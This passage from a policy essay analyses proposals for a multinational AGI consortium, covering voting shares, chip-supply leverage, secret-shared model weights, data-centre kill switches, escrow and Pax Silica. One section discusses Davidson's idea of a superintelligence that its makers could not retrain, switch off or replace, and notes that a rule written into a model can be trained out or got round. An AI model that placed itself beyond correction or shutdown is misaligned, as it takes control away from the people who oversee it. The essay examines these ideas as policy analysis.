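Parts of the proposal seem likely to frighten China. MacAskill wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would happen otherwise, so that it is "decisively ahead" and can slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead. China would see the enormous data centres but would have to trust that the project intended to slow down. Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose access to AI-related trade. China would also lose the hope of dividing the United States from its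 chip suppliers, which may be China's best peaceful way to compete.

But a consortium could also reduce the leader's exposure. A government that fears one erratic American president might fear him less if eight other governments had a say. China and Russia might also prefer a project that offered them benefits to a purely American one that offered them none, if they believed the offer. Forethought's note on world government supports giving outsiders such benefits for this reason. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by setting up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small. This is weak evidence of how states would respond to an AGI consortium, because nobody in Moscow thought that American telephone satellites would end Soviet independence.

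I estimate that a consortium would make an embargo much less likely and a war only slightly less likely, and that poor reassurance could cancel the reduction in the risk of war.

### Getting in, and what it costs

The allies can gain entry to the project by threatening to withhold supplies. When they join, they promise to keep supplying it, so they give up that threat. Whatever they get in return has to keep its value after that.

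The United States has several reasons to admit the other founders. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue. The other founders' 15% stake would bring in $150 billion of that, and later investors could add more. The project would also get foreign researchers who might refuse to work for a purely American one. It could secure priority access to chips, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and perhaps get its partners to sell the best chips only to it.

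The allies' main reason for joining is fear that if the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and might lose all their power. But the supply guarantees that attract Washington would weaken the allies. If the Netherlands or South Korea promised to sell only to the project, for example, it could not sell to China, the option that gives Davidson's plan its leverage.

Intelsat's founders dealt with a similar imbalance by signing a temporary agreement in 1964 and promising to negotiate a permanent one later. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept weak terms at first and wait. They were right to wait, because the permanent agreement of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT.

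MacAskill's draft treaty copies this arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. But waiting could weaken the allies' position, because a project that has AGI may soon be able to design and make its own chips. Its partners would then have nothing to withhold in the second negotiation. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if its dominance is growing. The allies should therefore try to secure the terms they most need in the first agreement.

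One valuable term in the proposal would place half the project's computing power in founding countries other than the United States. The United States has most of the world's AI compute today, so an even split of the project's machines would be a large change, and the machines would remain in those countries after the last chip delivery. The allies could also make their supply promises lapse automatically if Washington broke its side of the deal. Votes, shutdown rights and a divided copy of the weights might protect them further.

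MacAskill advises a small group of democracies to form a coalition before they approach the United States, because together they would have more bargaining power and could better check American power afterwards. The Europeans negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc for the same reason. The Americans found this quicker than a series of separate talks, but they insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight.

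Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand control none of the chokepoints in the table and work closely with American intelligence. A coalition of all eight partners might therefore settle for less than the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would on their own. Those four hold nearly all the leverage and are few enough to agree quickly. The argument for including the other four is that more governments would share any American retaliation.

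The best time for allies to ask for a consortium depends partly on what American leaders expect from AI. MacAskill thinks those leaders are more likely to expect AI to matter about as much as electricity than to expect an intelligence explosion. If they expect something like electricity, the allies' threats are hard to believe, but Washington has less reason to guard sole control and may welcome help with the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, the threats are more believable, and MacAskill expects the United States to accept larger losses. It might also value its monopoly far more. The allies would also have to allow time for talks, since even Intelsat's fast negotiations took two years from the American law to the signed agreement.

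### Pax Silica

The American-led Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a consortium today. Seven countries signed its declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

Accounts differ on when the Netherlands joined. Elcano lists it among the original members, but the Dutch trade minister signed in Washington on 24 June 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature the next day.

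Besides the United States, Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* lists six of MacAskill's nine founders as members, and Canada attended the launch as a guest. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement but attended the June summit as a non-signatory, as CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026) reports.

Pax Silica has no shared AI project. Elcano calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that the declaration had not yet led to clear, practical partnerships between governments and companies, and hopes for concrete investments by its first anniversary.

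Members don't appear to get any right to frontier models either. The declaration mentions "foundational models" only in a list of technologies the signatories intend to build trusted ecosystems for, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. In June, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) says it affirms a shared understanding about innovation and cooperation, which falls well short of guaranteeing access.

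Washington refused Britain an exemption from its order against Anthropic that month, although Britain had been a member of Pax Silica for six months. Elcano had expected Washington to put allies ahead of mere customers in a disruption. The Netherlands signed while the models were still unavailable abroad and while it was arguing with Washington over ASML, as IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) reports. Congress kept working on the MATCH Act even after the Dutch signed.

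The Dutch didn't give up much, though, because the declaration isn't binding and they can still decide whether to license ASML's exports. That could change if the members begin to coordinate their controls. In November 2026 ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The San Francisco Declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

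Neither the Netherlands nor Germany signed it. Japan and South Korea will be discussing how to protect their technology in groups that include the United States, so they would have to organise elsewhere if they wanted to withhold that technology from the United States.

### With the United States or without it

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a public-private partnership in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together. It resembles MacAskill's project, but Belfield puts more emphasis on chips as an incentive for countries outside the partnership. Under a companion agreement, only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI could import advanced chips. The allies would then use their control of chipmaking mainly to get other countries to regulate, and the United States would have little to fear from that control unless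 the partners quarreled.

In a blueprint from researchers at Oxford, middle powers would instead pool their resources to develop advanced AI without the United States. The project could include the Dutch, German, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, which would remain free to withhold exports from the American leader. But it would be exposed to American pressure, since its members would probably want chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan with American equipment. It would also start with far less computing power, so it might never catch up.

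A middle-power project could still be useful in a negotiation. A government with a reasonable project of its own can refuse a bad offer from Washington, and it can leave a consortium that has stopped treating it as a partner. The Europeans couldn't do either in 1964, because they couldn't build the satellites. A middle-power project would need to be good enough to make a threat to leave believable, which is a much lower standard than winning the race.

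## Checks inside a consortium and guarantees to outsiders

A country that joins the consortium gives up much of its power to threaten the project from outside, so it needs some way to restrain it from inside. MacAskill's proposal would give each founding country votes, part of the key to the model weights, and access to a switch that shuts down the data centres. Countries that stay outside would have to rely mostly on promises.

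### Who could outvote whom

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission and don't attack members. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments and to companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would get none.

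A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions include choosing the company that develops the AI, limiting what its constitution may contain, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. In the main text of Forethought's proposal, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only the votes. This may be an oversight, but it matters because the United States might have two-thirds of the votes by itself.

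If companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes, because company shares carry no votes. Its share is higher if countries in good standing can't vote. The proposal is unclear on whether they can. It says that votes follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only among the benefits for members.

| Who has bought the 23% | US votes if countries in good standing vote | US votes if they don't |
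|---|---|---|
| Governments | 52% | 57.8% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

Since the project sells these shares in stages, it would start in the bottom row. Other governments could bring the United States below two-thirds by buying a little over 1 of the 23 points if countries in good standing vote, or a little over 11 if they don't. If a training run costs $1 trillion, those purchases would cost about $10 billion and $110 billion respectively. But excluding a willing buyer is a major decision, so under the treaty's wording, the United States could use its early two-thirds majority to keep out any government whose purchase would end that majority, or to rewrite the treaty.

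The rule about founders would prevent this. The United States would need five of the other eight to agree, so the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could block it together. All four would have to refuse, because if Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand voted with the United States, it would need only one more vote.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, partly because few democratic leaders want to. If each of the nine governments had an independent 10% chance of wanting to abuse AGI, the chance that at least six would want to would be about 1 in 16,000. The real risk is much higher, because five of the six would only have to give in to American pressure.

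Even with the founders' rule, the partners could only block decisions. The United States would always have enough votes to defeat a proposal. Enforcing the project's own agreements counts as a major decision, so if the United States broke the treaty, its partners couldn't outvote it to impose a penalty. The list of major decisions covers deploying a model but doesn't clearly cover using one inside the project, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

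Some founders might not have a seat on the board, which is open to countries with more than 1% of the investment. An equal split of the 15% would give each of the eight almost 2%, but if they paid in proportion to the size of their economies, the Netherlands would have about 1% and New Zealand far less.

### Splitting the key to the weights

Votes would mean little if one government could take the model anyway. MacAskill therefore wants the project to encrypt the weights so that nobody can read them unless two-thirds of the founders agree. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of his proposal, suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. It could work like this:

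1. The project encrypts the weights file with a long random number, the key. The file is useless without it.
2. A computer turns the key into nine shares, gives one to each founder and erases the key.
3. When the founders want to use the model, at least six of them enter their shares into a secure machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file.

The second step relies on simple geometry. Take a smaller case with three founders, any two of whom can unlock the file, and let the key be 7. The computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

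y = 7 + 3x

The founders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, the key. A founder with one point can't find the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. To require six founders out of nine, the computer uses a curve with powers of *x* up to the fifth, which takes six points to determine. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that five shares together provide no information about the key.

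A thief would have to steal shares from six governments to unlock the weights. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, just as any four could block a major decision. But six of the eight founders other than the United States could unlock the weights without it, even though they could never outvote it. The United States might therefore insist on a design that always requires its share as well.

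These measures protect a stored file well, but they give much less protection to a model in use. Chips can run the model only if the weights are in readable form, so once six founders have unlocked the file, whoever controls the machines may be able to copy it. The project would probably run its best model nearly all the time, on many thousands of chips, half of them in the United States. Training has the same problem, because it keeps producing new versions of the weights, which are readable until someone encrypts them.

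The secure hardware discussed earlier could reduce the risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip, but it still needs much development.

The project could also run some of the model's layers in the United States and the rest in the Netherlands. Neither country would then have all the weights, and either could stop the model by cutting the link. But the model would need a round trip across the Atlantic for each word, which takes roughly a tenth of a second, so a single copy could write only about ten words a second. The project could keep its chips busy by running many copies at once, but each would still work slowly, and that would be a serious handicap in a close race with China.

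### Shutting down the data centres

The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches on the project's data centres. MacAskill includes the switches in case the United States takes full control of the sites after creating AGI.

Suppose American soldiers occupy the data centres in the United States, and Germany and Japan use their switches. If the switches only cut the power, the soldiers can reconnect it. If the switches send a signal that makes the chips destroy themselves, the soldiers can cut the cables before it arrives. A better design would make the chips stop unless they received fresh permission from the partners every day, so that cutting the cables would shut down the site. Even then, the United States would still have the chips and could try to remove the lock, perhaps with help from AGI.

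The proposal doesn't say how many founders must agree to a shutdown. If all nine had to, the United States could veto it. If one could act alone, a single government's mistake, or a successful hack of its system, could stop the project. If each founder had a 1% chance of such a failure each year, the chance of at least one false shutdown would be about 9% a year. Requiring any three founders to agree would cut it to less than 0.01%, if the failures were independent. But the United States could then prevent a justified shutdown by persuading enough of its partners to wait.

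MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse to accept such switches. He mentions a milder version from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half, it would keep half its computing power even if the other founders destroyed theirs. If better software halves the compute needed every eight months, as assumed earlier, the loss would set it back eight months.

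The partners might do better to keep their chips. If half the project's machines were in their countries, the partners could disconnect those machines from the United States and run the model themselves, provided that six partners could unlock the weights. The two halves of the project would then have equal computing power, instead of the sixteen-to-one gap that Europe faces today. This may be the strongest check in the proposal, and it depends more on where the machines are than on who holds the switches.

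However, splitting the project's machines equally wouldn't guarantee an equal contest, because the project wouldn't own all the chips in the United States. American companies would probably still have huge data centres for their customers, and a government willing to seize the project's sites could seize those too.

In a plan written for Forethought's newsletter, Davidson proposes kill switches that allies could use if Washington withdrew their access to AI, and these don't require a consortium. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a research group, and adds that the United States could instead build data centres where they would be easy to attack, such as in space.

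Threatening to destroy data centres might deter a sudden and complete break, but a government is more likely to reduce its partners' access gradually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) warns that leading AI states could exploit countries that depend on them by restricting services, selectively withholding the best capabilities or demanding unfavourable terms of trade. Britain would not destroy American data centres over a three-month delay in receiving a new version, and Washington would know that. Using a switch to pause a tenth of the chips for a week would be a more believable response.

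The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that if the deal broke down, each side's kill switches would destroy the compute the other had built since signing. Both countries would keep what they had learned, but neither could use the deal to stockpile chips and then break it.

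### Promising restraint

China and Brazil would hold no shares of the key and no switches. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince such countries that it wouldn't "trample" them, meaning use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Most of the analysis also applies to a consortium.

Two problems make reassurance difficult. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, is that a government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it will behave when nobody can resist it. Penalties that seem large today may also seem trivial then. The second, which they call the type shift problem, is that a government's intentions can change.

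A government can make a promise more believable by accepting some cost, but the cost has to be of the right kind. In Patell and Guest's model, a leader promises restraint, and another state decides whether to attack before the leader gains a decisive advantage. If nobody attacks, the leader decides whether to dominate. Let *V* be what an aggressive leader would gain by dominating, and *m* the cost of breaking its promise. It will keep the promise if

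m ≥ V

A sunk cost, such as money the leader has already spent on aid to its rivals, does not affect whether it chooses to dominate them. If an aggressive leader values domination at *V* and has spent *m*, it ends up with *V* − *m* if it dominates and −*m* if it holds back, so it always prefers to dominate. It would spend the money, wait until it was safe from attack and then break its word. Other states therefore learn little from such spending, since aggressive and peaceful leaders both have reason to do it.

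Public promises at least carry the right kind of penalty, because a government loses its reputation only if it breaks them. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and a country that dominated all the others would have little to fear from their disapproval. Patell and Guest think reputation alone is probably not enough to hold a government to its promises.

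Patell and Guest consider escrow more promising, though speculative. The United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked. If it got the deposit back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. The deposit would have to be enormous, because AGI could create fortunes much larger than today's. They suggest that it might include prized historical artefacts, because AI can't make more of them. The United States could also try to take the deposit back by force. But the holder could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, so the United States would have to strike both its victim and the holder at once.

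Computer chips would make a good deposit because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them over the internet. The consortium's data centres outside the United States would work in much the same way, but they would mainly protect the countries that hosted them. To punish an attack on Brazil, the German government would have to destroy chips in Germany and damage a project it partly owned. Brazil would have more reason to feel safe if some of the chips were in Brazil.

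A penalty could also take effect automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Russia could not veto their return, and Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. The consortium could copy it by making permission to run the American data centres expire every month unless six founders renewed it. The United States could then not escape a penalty by voting against it. But a false accusation could stop the project, and four founders could refuse renewal until they got other concessions.

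Congress could also make a surprise attack harder by requiring the president to consult it first. Patell and Guest warn that such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI might involve no soldiers and end in a day. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that Congress create an expert board with binding authority over key decisions in an American project. It also recommends that the project plan how to use a decisive advantage without resorting to violence, provoking retaliation or depriving its adversaries of their sovereignty, but concedes that this "may prove impossible".

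### Writing restraint into the AI

The leader could also try to build an AI that won't help it dominate anyone. MacAskill's draft treaty would let the founders put limits on the AI's constitution, for example to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty. They think this would send a useful signal even if the United States could get round it.

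A reliable guarantee would require much more. Other countries would need to know that users couldn't trick the model into breaking the rule, and that nobody had trained the rule out of it, which is easy to do with access to the weights. They would also need to know that the United States had no secret model without the rule, and that the model wouldn't help build a successor without it. Even with all this, a model that refused to plan an invasion might still invent technology that made one easy.

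Davidson wants a superintelligence that would refuse to help the United States crush other countries. He says that for this guarantee to hold, the United States would have to be unable to retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. This would in effect permanently hand military and political power to the AI, which he expects many Americans to find insane. To check the guarantee, other countries would need to judge whether people and other AIs could overpower the system, which Davidson compares to working out who would win a civil war.

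In an edited version of the plan, *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, he suggests that the commitment could be temporary, lasting two years, for example. That might cover a software-only intelligence explosion, after which he expects control of the chip supply chain to give the allies more leverage again. Washington would accept a temporary commitment more easily, but the allies would be no safer than before if the United States could build its own chips by the time it expired.

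### Would benefits prevent an attack?

An imperfect guarantee could still prevent a war. Suppose China gives an 80% chance to each of the three things that Patell and Guest say a rival could doubt, which puts the chance of all three at about 51%. The last of the three is that the United States would use its advantage to destroy other states. If China half believed a guarantee that this wouldn't happen, it would halve that probability to 40%, and the chance of all three would fall to about 26%. That is below the 33% at which China would attack an American project in the earlier example.

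The consortium would also give countries in good standing benefits they could lose: a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to its AI, trade in AI-related products, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would get none of these.

Half of the 10% stake would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, and 150 countries with 6 billion people shared the 10%, a country of 5 million would get about $75 per person, but India would get only about $9. That is unlikely to change anyone's mind about war. If AGI raised the profits fifty-fold, India would get about $430 per person, which might be enough to change some minds.

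Suppose these benefits are worth 100 to China, on the scale where domination would be a loss of 1,000 and an attack would be a loss of 200, with a 60% chance of success. If China thinks domination is 40% likely, it expects to gain 240 by attacking, which is more than the 200 it would lose. But an attack would also forfeit the benefits, which China thinks it has a 60% chance of receiving. This adds 60 to the expected loss from attacking, and the total of 260 is enough to deter China. The benefits deter China less as it becomes more afraid of domination, because it thinks it is less likely to receive them. If it thinks domination is 50% likely, the benefits add only 50, and China attacks because the expected gain of 300 exceeds the expected loss of 250.

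The bloc could break these promises once it no longer feared anyone. It could also withhold the benefits without openly breaking them, since it decides by a major vote which countries are in good standing. For example, it might treat spying as aggression and cut off a country that had only tried to find out what the project was doing.

The best reason to believe the promises is that the bloc might give up very little by keeping them. If AGI made its members many times richer, they could give away a tenth of the profits and hardly notice. A government that had no desire to conquer Brazil would lose nothing by promising not to. The smaller members would also have a selfish reason to object if the United States broke its word to Brazil, because it might break its word to them next. These incentives would not stop a government that wanted power for its own sake.

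### Shareholders instead of members

Under a proposal called open global investment, companies would keep developing AGI, and foreign citizens, investment funds and governments could buy their shares. One version would cap each country's holding at about 20%. The host government would still regulate the companies, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. The companies could put some of their data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

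The proposal would need fewer new institutions than a consortium, because markets and property law already exist. It might also spread ownership more widely than a national project would. Worldwide share ownership scores roughly 0.9 on the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score 0.96. If powerful people in China owned shares in the leading American company, they would also lose money by attacking it.

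But a share in the profits doesn't give a country access to the AI. If foreign governments had owned a third of Anthropic in June 2026, the Commerce Department could still have ordered the company to cut them off. The host government could also break its promise not to nationalise, and foreign shareholders would then have to sue it in its own courts or retaliate.

Countries that held shares could at least still retaliate. Buying shares doesn't oblige the Netherlands to keep supplying chipmaking machines, so it could still threaten to stop. Members of a consortium would have more control over AGI than shareholders, but would be expected to give up more of their outside leverage in return.

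### Keeping the threats

Under the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites, far from cities, and develop AI there. It would threaten to cut off any country that broke the rules, first from the best models, then from all advanced models, and finally from most of its computing power.

Member states could also act without the organisation's approval. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off the machines and, as a last resort, any country with suitable missiles could bomb a site. These powers are meant to restrain the organisation as well as its members. The plan extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to a shared project.

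The low threshold is an improvement on MacAskill's voting rules. Under his rules, the United States could defeat any attempt to punish it, but it couldn't stop 30% of the members from using a switch. However, any 15 countries in an organisation of 50 could also close the project over an unrelated quarrel.

Setting this up would be much harder, because the United States would have to give up control of most of its frontier computing power while it was ahead. The plan relies on Europe to push for this. France and Britain would strengthen their nuclear forces and say in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which AI projects they would regard as a threat. The plan draws on the essay *Coercive Cooperation*, which proposes using strategic pressure to overcome barriers to deals that benefit both sides, rather than to force concessions. An American president might still see such a warning from France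 as an attempt to force concessions, and France and Britain would be reluctant to risk their alliance with the United States by issuing one.

The organisation would start with a strong executive, modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community. France proposed that community in May 1950, and it began work in the summer of 1952. Two years is quick for a new international body, but an intelligence explosion might take only months. Governments could save time by agreeing on the easier parts first, such as putting new data centres in several countries and fitting them with switches that a minority could use.
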